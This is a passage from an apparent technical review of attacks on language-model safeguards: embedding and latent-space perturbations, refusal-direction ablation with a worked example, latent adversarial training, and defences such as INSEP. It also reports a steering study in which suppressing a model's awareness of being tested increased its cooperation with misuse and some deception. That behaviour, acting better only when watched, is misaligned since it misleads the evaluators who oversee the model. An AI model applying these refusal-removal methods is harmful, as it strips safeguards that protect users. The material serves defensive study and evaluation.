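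A tester can also measure damage relative to the size of the perturbation, as the Latent Vulnerability Score in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) does. The score is the fall in a reply's harmlessness score per unit of perturbation, with perturbation size on a logarithmic scale so that a few huge perturbations don't dominate. Unlike a plain success rate, it distinguishes a model that fails under a small perturbation from one that fails only under a large one. But a model that is already harmful without any perturbation scores near zero, because its harmlessness has little room to fall, so testers need to read the score alongside the model's ordinary behaviour.

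### Perturbations for one prompt and for many

A per-prompt perturbation is fitted to a single request. A universal perturbation is a single δ that has to work on many requests, so the tester minimises the average of their losses:

L(δ) = (1/N) Σ L_i(δ)

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much text a single perturbation can control. He changed the activations of a prompt's first few tokens, just after the embedding layer, and tried to make small open models continue with a chosen string of random tokens, which no model would write unprompted. In a model with 1.4 billion weights, changing the activations of one token was enough to control about 120 output tokens exactly in half of the attempts.

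An attacker can control many output tokens through one embedding because an embedding contains far more bits than the choice of a token. In the smallest Pythia model that Fort tested, a token's embedding has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits, while picking one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes 15.6 bits. If every bit were used, one embedding could control 525 output tokens. Fort measured 24, so the attacker had to control about 22 bits of input for each bit of output. When the attacker replaced input tokens in the same model instead, it took about eight of them to control one output token. Fort concludes that turning text into tokens is itself a strong defence, because it leaves the attacker so few bits to control.

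He describes the number of input bits needed to control each output bit as remarkably constant, between about 16 and 25. That fits the five Pythia models, but Microsoft's Phi-1 needed 49. The largest of the five Pythia models also gave the attacker less control than the second largest, even though its embeddings were longer. The exact law is therefore less certain than the general finding that an attacker can control a long output by changing one vector.

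If a tester checks whether a model still knows a fact by optimising a vector with the answer as its target, the vector may simply encode the answer. In that case, the reply is no evidence of what the model knew. Random strings are the hardest text to encode in a vector. Ordinary prose takes far fewer bits because the model can already predict much of it, so a vector that supplies a few key facts might produce a much longer reply.

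A universal perturbation has less room to encode the answers itself. In Fort's formula, the number of tokens that a vector can fix in each reply is inversely proportional to the number of prompts it must work on, and his experiments with up to eight prompts fit that pattern. A vector that could fix 120 tokens for one prompt could fix 15 for each of eight prompts and, if the pattern continues, about one for each of a hundred. If a single vector elicits detailed and different answers to a hundred requests, most of the content must come from the model. Answers to requests not used in the optimisation are even stronger evidence. A tester can also choose a target opening that contains none of the answer.

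### Embedding attacks on open models

Schwinn and colleagues introduced embedding attacks as a threat to models whose weights are public. They tested four open models, including LlamaGuard, which Meta built to screen other models' inputs and outputs. Keeping the weights fixed, they appended a few vectors to each harmful request and optimised them until the model began its reply by agreeing. They didn't change the request's embeddings because doing so risked overfitting and worse text. They set no limit on the size of the vectors because they wanted the worst-case output.

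Vectors fitted to each request got past the refusals of all four models on 99% to 100% of requests. A request counted as broken if any attempt during the optimisation produced a reply without a stock refusal phrase. When only the first reply containing the target opening counted, the rate for Llama 2 was 68.5%. The higher figure applies to an attacker who can look at many replies and keep the one that worked, which is realistic for someone with the weights on their own machine.

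Schwinn and colleagues also compared universal embedding attacks with fine-tuning, which can also undo refusal training with little compute. They optimised one set of vectors on 130 requests and tested it on the other three quarters of the dataset. Fifty steps of fine-tuning produced harmful replies to 88.8% of the test requests. The embedding attack matched that after 30 steps and reached 93.6% after 90, while using less memory. Fine-tuning also requires examples of harmful replies, whereas the embedding attack needs only a request and an agreeable opening. They reported that embedding attacks were four orders of magnitude faster than suffix attacks.

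Counting refusal phrases is a weak test, so the paper adds two checks. A classifier rated three of the four models' replies as significantly more toxic under attack, with no significant difference for Vicuna. The replies also had lower perplexity than the models' ordinary replies, so the attack was not just producing noise. But the paper did not check whether the answers were correct. A model pushed into agreeing may make something up, in which case the attack has broken the refusal without getting any real help.

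Schwinn and colleagues also used embedding attacks to look for knowledge that a developer had tried to delete through unlearning, which is training that tries to make a model forget something. One public example was a Llama 2 model that researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Schwinn and colleagues wrote 55 questions about the books and used target openings that did not give away the answers. The original Llama 2 answered 34.5% correctly and the unlearned model 3.6%. The best embedding attack raised the unlearned model's score to 30.9%, partly by also reading out predictions from the model's middle layers.

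That figure makes the recovery look nearly complete, but a question counted as answered if the right answer appeared in any of several outputs. The original model scored 34.5% when asked each question once. When Schwinn and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question from the unlearned model, without any attack, the right answer appeared for 27.8% of questions. Combining sampling with the attack raised this to 38.2%, more than the original model's score. Much of the apparent recovery may come from having many tries, and a fair comparison would give the original model as many. Still, the forgotten answers were easy to find again, which is a serious problem for unlearning.

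These experiments support the warning about per-prompt vectors. Attacks worked better when they were universal rather than fitted to one question, and when they used fewer free vectors. Schwinn and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, in which the attack uses the extra freedom to produce the target opening instead of drawing out what the model knows. On TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented people, the number of vectors made little difference. For two unlearning methods, the attack raised a score for word overlap with the right answer from 0.28 and 0.26 to at least 0.49.

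Researchers have mostly used later embedding attacks to test claims that a defence works. The clearest case is circuit breakers, which GCG broke on only 2% of requests. The original paper, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), tested two defended models with an embedding attack, which succeeded on 15.7% and 9.6% of requests. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) reports that this attack was very sensitive to its step size. Three simple changes to the attack raised its success rate to 100% on both models, measured with the same evaluation script.

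The same improved attack also reached 100% on Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral, none of which had circuit breakers. Without a size limit, the attack breaks every model it has been tried on, so a 100% success rate is little help in judging which model is safer. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* recommends embedding attacks as a sanity check and advises caution about any report of high robustness against unlimited ones. If a model seems to resist an attack that breaks every other model, the tester should first suspect a problem with the attack. The paper also calls embedding attacks unrealistically strong as a test of models that people can reach only through a company's interface.

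### Perturbing hidden layers

A tester can add a vector to a model's hidden activations as well as to its embeddings. Casper, Schulze and colleagues argue for attacking these deeper layers because the space of possible inputs is so vast that finding one that triggers a failure may be hopeless. By its middle layers, a model has turned the input into a more compressed and abstract form, and perturbing that form may trigger the failure even if no one knows which input would. However, some activation patterns cannot arise from any real input, so a latent perturbation may reveal failures that no text could cause. Whether a model that resists latent attacks also resists text attacks is a separate question.

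The choice of layer affects what the test measures. After the last layer, a single table turns activations into token scores, so a tester who changes those activations can make any model write any token, however well its developer trained it. A perturbation near the input passes through most of the model's computation, which gives the model more chance to undo it. Fort tried later layers in some exploratory runs and found that his attack worked equally well there. Casper, Schulze and colleagues searched over layers and chose fairly early ones, such as layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results by changing four evenly spaced layers at once, with a separate limit for each. A tester who tries 32 layers and reports only the best result has in effect made 32 attempts, and should disclose this in the report.

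An attack can also be untargeted or targeted. In an untargeted attack, the tester raises the loss on the correct reply and accepts any other output. If the correct next word after "The sky is" is "blue", the attack succeeds when the model writes "green", "clear" or nonsense. In a targeted attack, the tester lowers the loss on one particular wrong reply, such as "green". Targeted attacks usually suit safeguard tests better, because a model that writes nonsense has not given harmful help.

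*Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models* (2026) reports that targeted changes to hidden activations can suppress refusals, and recommends that companies that publish model weights test for this.

### Latent adversarial training

Developers can also train against these attacks. Adversarial training means attacking a model during training and teaching it to behave well anyway. Latent adversarial training (LAT) does this with perturbations of hidden activations:

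minimise over weights θ: Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, h + δ, correct reply)

The inner part searches for the perturbation that does the most damage to the current model. The outer part adjusts the weights so that the model still gives the correct reply, and the two alternate. Casper, Schulze and colleagues, who used the untargeted version written here, wanted to protect a model against failures its developer had not foreseen, such as trojans, rather than against people who can edit its activations. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden fault that somebody plants in the training data so that a particular trigger makes the model misbehave.

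The researchers implanted trojans in an image classifier, a text classifier and Llama-2-7B-Chat, then trained each model further on clean data. They compared latent adversarial training (LAT) with ordinary adversarial training and training with random perturbations. LAT's clearest gains were on images, where it improved a combined measure of accuracy and robustness to 18 unseen kinds of attack by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. On text classification, its advantage was about 1%. On text generation, the results depended on the data, and ordinary adversarial training removed the trojans better in one of two experiments. Every method, including LAT, entrenched the trojans further under some settings. The paper did not test jailbreaks.

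Sheshadri and colleagues did test them, using a targeted version. Their perturbations push the model towards a harmful reply, and the training teaches it to refuse anyway. They perturbed only the activations for the prompt, not the reply. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded against Llama 3 8B. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request over several rounds. In prefilling, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply. The many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples before adding a GCG suffix.

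| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The training used none of these attacks, so the resistance generalised. On Llama 2, LAT needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model than an earlier defence that generated GCG suffixes during training, and it did as well or better on all but one measure. Llama 3's accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell slightly, from 63.8% to 61.3%. The automatic judge may have overstated how often attacks still succeeded, since Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the successes it recorded were false.

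On Llama 3, the last column combines two kinds of adversarial training, and no model had embedding training alone, so the hidden layers' contribution can't be determined from the table. In a separate comparison, models trained against untargeted perturbations held up about as well against some attacks and much worse against others. None of the six attacks changed embeddings or activations, so the results don't show how the model would perform against the kind of attack it was trained on.

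LAT also helped with trojans, and the targeted version did much better than the untargeted version, which had mixed results on text in the study by Casper, Schulze and colleagues. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models with planted triggers and trained them without knowing the triggers, using only a rough idea of the bad behaviour. Ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to prefer one reply over another, did little and in one case strengthened the trojan. Adding LAT removed the trojan in all five models. An important difference between the studies is that the targeted attack pushed the model towards harmful text during training, while the untargeted attack had no information about the planted behaviour.

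Sheshadri and colleagues still managed to jailbreak their own trained Llama 3 model by hand with an innocent-sounding prompt, though they found it relatively hard to break. They also used LAT to strengthen unlearning of hazardous biology and computer-security knowledge. With one unlearning method, LAT lowered the model's score on a multiple-choice biology test from 62.5% to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Repeated retraining on just two examples then raised it to 55.4%. Averaged over all their unlearning experiments, this retraining closed 60% of the gap to the original model with LAT and 75% without it.

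Human attackers may be a bigger problem than the table suggests, because every attack in it uses a single message. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) tested four defences against skilled people who attacked over whole conversations. Their success rates were between 19% and 65% higher than those of automated attacks. Low success rates for single-message attacks are therefore weak evidence that any defence, including LAT, would hold up against a person who attacks over a whole conversation.

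### Steering as a test

Steering also changes hidden activations, but the tester chooses the change instead of optimising it. The tester records the model's activations on prompts that involve a concept and on matched prompts that don't, then subtracts the average without the concept from the average with it. If the averages are (1.2, 0.4) with the concept and (0.2, 0.4) without it, the concept vector is (1, 0). Adding a multiple of this vector while the model runs should strengthen the concept, and subtracting one should weaken it. Subtracting 0.3 of the vector from an activation of (0.8, 0.5) gives (0.5, 0.5). Refusal-direction ablation would instead remove the activation's whole component along a direction, leaving (0, 0.5) in this example.

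The method tests only whether a particular internal representation affects behaviour. It needs no loss, target or search, so it doesn't look for the worst case. Testers can use it to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, its test scores will overstate how well it behaves elsewhere. Testers can suppress the representation of being tested and see whether the behaviour gets worse.

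Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity, describes such an experiment. The experiment followed the method in Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Opus 4.6, which also applied steering to tests of deception, sycophancy and biology knowledge. Anthropic built three vectors from matched prompts. The first contrasted an agent that recognises it is being tested with one that doesn't, the second monitored with unmonitored outputs, and the third an agent that behaves differently when watched with one that doesn't. Anthropic also built control vectors from unrelated sentence pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving, to check whether any steering at all would change the results.

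Anthropic then subtracted the vectors at every layer while an automated auditor tested the model in scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior. At a strength of 1.0, the change was as long as the average activation in the middle layer. Anthropic used 0.1, roughly the strongest setting that kept garbled output negligible.

Suppressing the vectors reduced how often the model mentioned being tested and moderately increased its misaligned behaviour. Most of the increase came from cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. Deception and compliance with harmful instructions in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) contributed less, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Steering with random vectors had small or statistically insignificant effects. Even when steered, the model misbehaved less often than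 unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The result suggests that some of Mythos Preview's good behaviour in tests depended on representations linked to being tested, but that most of it did not. Anthropic ran the experiment on an early version of the model and with slightly different scenarios from its main audit, so the numbers don't directly apply to the released version. The vectors may also represent more than awareness of being tested. A prompt about an agent under test may share features with a prompt about a suspicious user, and suppressing those features could make the model less wary of misuse. The train sentences can't rule this out, because they control only for the general disturbance that steering causes.

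It is also hard to know how well the vectors captured the model's awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic measured this awareness separately, using a tool that turns activations into short text descriptions. By that measure, the model showed awareness in 7.6% of audit turns, mostly without mentioning it, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. The rate was about 0.3% in ordinary use inside the company. A detector built by subtracting averages, much as the steering vectors were, agreed only weakly with the descriptions.

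A small effect at a strength of 0.1 also doesn't show what stronger steering would do. Anthropic couldn't test that with the same vectors, because higher strengths began to garble the output. Anthropic's system card for the newer Claude Mythos 5 still reports significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the model does not always put into words.

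## Removing the refusal direction

Refusal-direction ablation removes an activation's whole component along one direction, whereas steering adds or subtracts a fixed amount of a vector. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that removing one direction sharply reduced refusals in all 13 open chat models they tried.

### Computing the direction and projecting it out

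The tester needs one set of requests that the model refuses and another that it answers. For each request, the tester records the activation at a chosen layer, at a token just before the model starts its reply. The method then has three steps:

1. Average the activations over each set and subtract: r = (average on refused requests) − (average on answered requests).
2. Divide by the length of r to get a direction of length 1: r̂ = r / ‖r‖.
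3. Remove that direction from every activation x, at every layer and token: x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂.

The dot product r̂ · x multiplies matching entries and adds the results, which gives the distance that x extends along r̂.

Suppose each activation has two numbers. The model refuses requests A and B, whose activations are (3, 5) and (5, 3), and answers C and D, whose activations are (0, 1) and (2, −1). The averages are (4, 4) and (1, 0), so their difference is r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

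| Request | Activation | r̂ · x | After ablation | After adding r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (refused) | (3, 5) | 5.8 | (−0.48, 0.36) | |
| B (refused) | (5, 3) | 5.4 | (1.76, −1.32) | |
| C (answered) | (0, 1) | 0.8 | (−0.48, 0.36) | (3, 5) |
| D (answered) | (2, −1) | 0.4 | (1.76, −1.32) | (5, 3) |

After ablation, A has the same activation as C, and B the same as D, so later layers can't treat the refused requests differently. This example uses numbers that make the match exact, but real requests don't pair up exactly. Real activations also have thousands of numbers, so removing one direction leaves nearly all their information intact.

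Arditi and colleagues show that a one-time edit to the weights has exactly the same effect as removing the refusal direction while the model runs. Anyone can run the edited copy like an ordinary model. Both methods are often called "abliteration".

### The original experiments and their controls

The 13 models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. Arditi and colleagues computed each direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, none of which appeared in the final tests. They dropped harmful requests that the model was likely to answer and harmless ones that it was likely to refuse.

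This gave one candidate direction for each combination of layer and token position, and the researchers chose among them using separate validation requests. A good candidate had to suppress refusals when removed, cause them when added, and barely change the model's predictions on harmless requests. The researchers also excluded the last layers, because a direction found there might only represent the word "I", which opens many refusals. Removing that direction would block the word without affecting the decision to refuse.

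Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablation lowered the refusal rates and produced replies that a separate safety classifier marked as unsafe. On 159 HarmBench requests, the effect depended heavily on the system prompt:

| Model | Request alone | Ablation, default system prompt | Ablation, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
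| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default system prompt contains explicit safety instructions, and the ablated models still resisted most of the requests when it was in place, so something other than the deleted direction must have helped them. The wording alone did not seem to explain the gap between the two families, so Arditi and colleagues suspect that they respond differently to system prompts in general. Anyone with the weights can omit the system prompt, so the last column is the better guide to the risk from an open model.

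Ablation did little damage to general ability. Llama 3 70B went from 79.9% to 79.8% on a general-knowledge test and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics. Apart from Qwen 7B and Yi 34B, the models stayed within the 99% confidence intervals of their original scores on such tests. But scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. For the largest model in each family, the drop was 1.0 to 3.5 points. TruthfulQA's questions cover topics such as conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to what models learn to refuse.

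### Adding the direction to harmless requests

Any two sets of prompts have different average activations, so a difference between refused and answered requests is not evidence that the model uses that difference to decide whether to refuse. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of Qwen3-8B. The classifiers perfectly separated prompts about food from prompts about technology, and also separated 48 prompts with randomly shuffled labels. Each activation has thousands of numbers, so with only a few dozen prompts, some direction will separate almost any two groups.

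Removing the direction is a better test, because it shows whether refusal depends on the direction. But the model might also refuse less because the removal damaged it in general. Arditi and colleagues therefore ran the converse test, adding r to the activations at one layer while the models processed 100 harmless requests. The models began to refuse these requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga and warned that yoga could be dangerous. In the toy example, adding r to C gives the activation of A.

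Removing the direction suppresses refusal, and adding it makes the model write fluent refusals to harmless questions, which general damage would not do. Together, the two tests support the causal claim that the amount of this direction in the activations affects whether the model refuses. They don't establish what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could stand for "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning. Researchers now commonly use both tests to validate a direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses them on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with a direction computed from refused and non-refused prompts instead of harmful and harmless ones.

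### Whether one direction is enough

A direction could pass both tests even if other directions also controlled refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to look for such directions. They started from a random direction and adjusted it until removing it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it left replies to harmless requests unchanged. The resulting directions suppressed refusal about as well as the difference-of-averages direction and did about 40% less damage to TruthfulQA scores.

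They then searched for regions of such directions, called cones. A cone contains every combination of a few basis directions in which no weight is negative. If the basis is (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative. To test a cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and ablated each one separately. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions failed to remove refusal, though this increase was smaller in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones.

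A cone could still reflect a single mechanism that many directions disturb. Even perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent. Removing the component along (1, 0) from an activation of (2, 3) leaves (0, 3), so the amount along (0, 1) does not change at that layer. But the next layer computes its output from the altered activation and may add less of (0, 1). Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

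They therefore introduced a stricter test, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the presence of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed. Later ones tended to suppress refusal less well, but all did better than random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together worked better than removing the difference of averages, whereas combining differences of averages from several layers did not help. This is their best evidence for more than one mechanism. One weakness is that they generated the target replies by removing the original direction, so the search trained every new direction to reproduce the same behaviour.

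Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, argue that the directions worth removing are closely related, not perpendicular. A single average over all harmful requests hides the differences among them. Their method places 16 points among the harmful activations, each representing a local group, and subtracts the average harmless activation from each point to get a direction. A search then picks two to seven of these directions to ablate together. The table shows success rates on the same 159 HarmBench requests for some of their eight models.

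| Model | Difference of averages | Best direction found with Wollschläger and colleagues' method | Several related directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.1% | 32.1% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 81.1% | 83.0% | 88.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.9% | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | 5.0% | 1.3% | 25.8% |

Ablating several directions worked better than ablating one on all eight models, but part of the gain may come from the larger search, which tried hundreds of combinations on validation requests. The single direction got far fewer attempts. The baselines also differ from those in the original paper. Piras and colleagues could not reproduce the 22.6% success rate that Arditi and colleagues reported for Llama 2 7B, and their Qwen 7B answered 43% of the requests before any ablation, compared with 7% in the original paper.

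In a later replication on Qwen2.5-7B, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, found that ablating a single direction worked better than the several-direction method. They used a classifier to rate the harmfulness of replies from 0 to 1, and the average ratings were 0.80 and 0.20. Piras and colleagues had found the reverse on the same model, with success rates of 78% for a single direction and 96% for several. The two groups used different requests, judges and implementations, and those choices apparently matter at least as much as the number of directions.

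*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) partly reconciles these findings. It compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made on safety grounds, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is unclear. Each kind has its own direction, and the safety-related directions lie closer to one another than to the rest. Yet steering along any of them gives nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of refusal features that all kinds share, with further features that shape the style of each kind. Ablating one direction leaves other refusal components in place, so one direction may be enough to increase refusal but not to remove it. A tester who ablates one direction and still gets refusals therefore has only weak evidence that the safeguard is robust.

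### Recognising harm and refusing

In the original experiments, the harmful requests are also the ones the model refuses, so the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests may mix a representation of harm with a representation of refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds that activations at the last token of the request group by whether the request is harmful, while activations at the tokens the chat format adds after the request group by whether the model will refuse. Deleting the added tokens lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 59% on Llama 3 8B and from 100% to 85% on Llama 2 7B. In a task designed to separate the two representations, steering along the harm direction and steering along the refusal direction had opposite effects on the reply. A model may therefore represent a request as harmful and still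 answer it.

Frank describes a similar split in three stages. The model detects a concept, a learned policy routes it towards a type of response, and the model generates that response. He studied political censorship in open models, most of them from Chinese developers, because he could check the replies against known facts. In four models he removed the direction that separated politically sensitive prompts from matched controls. Three then gave accurate answers. The fourth invented wrong historical events in 72% of its replies, which Frank attributes to overlap between the directions that store the facts and the censorship. He also removed sentiment, formality and random directions as controls, and concluded that the effect was specific to the political direction.

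The routing differed between developers. In models from three of them, the political direction was almost perpendicular to the direction for refusing harmful requests, while in a fourth developer's model the two nearly coincided in the early layers. Directions taken from one model did not work in another, so a tester has to compute them separately for each model.

Frank also found that, over three generations of one model family, refusals of political questions fell from 25% to zero, while the slant of answers towards the official position rose to the maximum on his scale. Someone counting only refusals would misread this change, and ablating a refusal direction reveals little about a model that controls content in this way. OpenAI's safe-completion training for GPT-5 also moves away from flat refusals, so a test that measures only refusals may miss much of that safeguard's effect. Frank's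 evidence concerns political censorship and comes from small prompt sets, so it is less certain whether safety training routes harmful requests in the same way.

### Resistance across models

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) tested four public tools for removing refusals on sixteen models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Young used the full set of models only to check which tools ran on which models. He measured remaining refusals on eight models with one tool, and compared the tools' effects on general ability on three models. He counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, which he calls a coarse proxy.

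Removing the refusal direction sometimes reduced models' ability more than the original experiments suggested. Scores on a school mathematics test changed by between +1.5 and −18.8 points, depending on the tool and the model, and the largest drop was about a quarter of that model's original score. The 1.5-point gain is close to the measurement error of about 1.3 points. Two of the simpler tools lowered the average mathematics score on the three shared models by less than 0.3 points. A tester who sees an ablated model fail at a hard task should therefore check whether the edit damaged the model.

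*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether safety measures applied during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, make refusals harder to remove. The study used versions of a 1.7-billion-weight model whose developers had varied the pretraining data. Some versions used only text rated safe. Others added unsafe text rewritten as cautionary material, tags marking harmful content, example refusals, or all of these. The researchers tested these versions and four widely used open models, ten models in total, before and after ablation on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. The version that combined every measure kept nearly all its refusals. The version trained only on safe text and the one that added only rewritten text both lost many of theirs.

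The edit may have been weak, however. As they describe it, they subtracted each group's own average from its activations before looking for the direction along which the activations vary most. Subtracting the averages removes the difference between them, which is what Arditi and colleagues use. In the toy example, this method would select (0.71, −0.71), almost at a right angle to the refusal direction (0.6, 0.8). Their finding that Qwen3 lost no refusals may therefore be due more to the weak edit than to any robustness in Qwen3. The comparison between versions is more informative because they all received the same edit.

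Developers might also have made newer models more resistant, as some users of these tools report. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer releases from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. Every model got the same search budget and the same limit on how far its predictions for harmless prompts could shift. An automatic judge then counted how many of 972 harmful prompts, none used in the search, each edited model still refused. Young tested direction-based methods and one method that edits the weights without assuming any direction.

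After direction-based removal, the newer model of each pair refused between 1 point less and 37 points more than the older one. With the other method, the range was from 26 points less to 34 points more. Only one increase, for OLMo under the direction-based methods, clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs. In the Gemma pair, the apparent increase under direction-based methods came from a set of prompts about malicious code and reversed on the public prompt sets. The results do not show that newer models generally resist ablation better. They also apply only to the fixed search budget, and an attacker with more time might reduce refusals further.

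### Defences against ablation

Young's 2026 paper reviews several defences that train a model to keep refusing even after an attacker ablates (removes) its refusal direction. In one experiment on Llama 3 8B, training against ablation cut the attack's success rate from 53% to 10%. Another defence teaches the model to give longer refusals, which spreads the refusal signal over many tokens. Ablation then lowered refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% in undefended models. Defences built for other attacks may not carry over. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attacker who could try 96 versions of the ablation and keep the best had success rates of 79% to 98% against defences built for harmful fine-tuning, compared with 99% without a defence.

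Brugere and colleagues instead attack the estimate itself. Their defence, INSEP, trains the model so that harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction. It lowers a measure of separability, where p = r̂ · x:

d = (average p on harmful − average p on harmless)² / (variance of p on harmful + variance of p on harmless)

In the toy example, p is 5.8 and 5.4 for the refused requests and 0.8 and 0.4 for the answered ones, so d = 25 / 0.08 = 312.5. If training changed these values to 1 and 5 for the refused requests and 0 and 4 for the answered ones, d would fall to 1 / 8 = 0.125. An attacker could still subtract the averages to get a direction, but it would carry little information about refusal. Other terms in the training loss keep the model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones as before, so refusal has to depend on something that projecting out the estimated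 direction does not remove.

The study compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models, using four attacks that edit the weights and one that writes the opening of the reply. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average harm rating after single-direction ablation was 0.05 with INSEP and 0.80 without a defence. Against an automated tool that searches for the best edit, the ratings were 0.17 with INSEP and 0.85 without a defence. The model's general-knowledge score did not fall.

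Brugere and colleagues also checked whether defended models still worked, because a broken model gets a low harm rating too. A defence that disguises the refusal signal lowered Qwen2.5-7B's harm rating to 0.04, but only 54% of the model's replies were coherent. Latent adversarial training lowered a small Llama model's rating to 0.003, but the model refused 86% of harmless requests. INSEP ranked first on all eight models on a combined score for low harm, usable replies and retained knowledge, with an average of 0.80 against 0.56 for the next best defence.

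INSEP's developers ran this comparison and designed the combined score. Most of the attackers' prompts also overlapped with INSEP's training data, although Brugere and colleagues report that the defence held when an attacker used entirely different prompts. More seriously, no attacker optimised a new direction on the defended model, as Wollschläger and colleagues' method could. INSEP makes one way of estimating the direction unreliable, but as with gradient masking, a different method might still find a direction that works. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to stop every attacker. They also did not test fine-tuning.

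### Removable refusal or missing knowledge

Two models may refuse every question about a dangerous subject for different reasons. One may have learned the subject during pretraining and then learned to refuse, while the other may know almost nothing about it because its developer filtered it out of the training data. Ordinary testing shows the same refusal rate for both. After ablation, the first should answer correctly and the second should give vague or wrong answers. Ablation therefore helps show whether a safeguard consists of refusal, which someone with the weights may be able to remove, or of missing knowledge, which ablation does not supply.

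To tell these apart, the tester has to score whether answers are correct as well as whether the model refuses. Agnihotri and colleagues counted only refusals, so their study doesn't show how much dangerous knowledge the models trained on filtered data still had. An experiment that Young cites in his 2026 paper measured both. Ablation raised the rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but revealed little extra skill on a computer-security task, where the score rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

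Wrong answers after ablation are harder to interpret, because they may come from missing knowledge or from damage caused by the edit. In Frank's study, for example, one model invented historical events. Testers can check for damage by asking the ablated model harmless questions of similar difficulty. They can also fine-tune a copy of the model to see whether it then answers correctly.

Ablation does not change the request, so it does not find an input that an outside user could type. There is some evidence, though, that text can affect the same mechanism. Arditi and colleagues found that one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B suppressed the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length did not. With the suffix added, the components that write the direction attended less to the request and more to the suffix. Wollschläger and colleagues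 added a term to GCG's loss that rewards suppressing one of their independent directions, and the resulting suffixes succeeded on 36% of requests. Both results required a separate search for the text, and the first comes from one suffix on one small model.

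## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

An attack success rate depends on the judge, which is the rule, model or person that decides whether each reply counts as a success. The simplest rule, which Zou and colleagues used, counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even if the reply is nonsense or wrong.

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published attack that translates requests into Scots Gaelic. The attack's reported success rate against GPT-4 was 43%, but the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried a similar attack on Vicuna and found that 31 of 50 replies only translated the request back into English.

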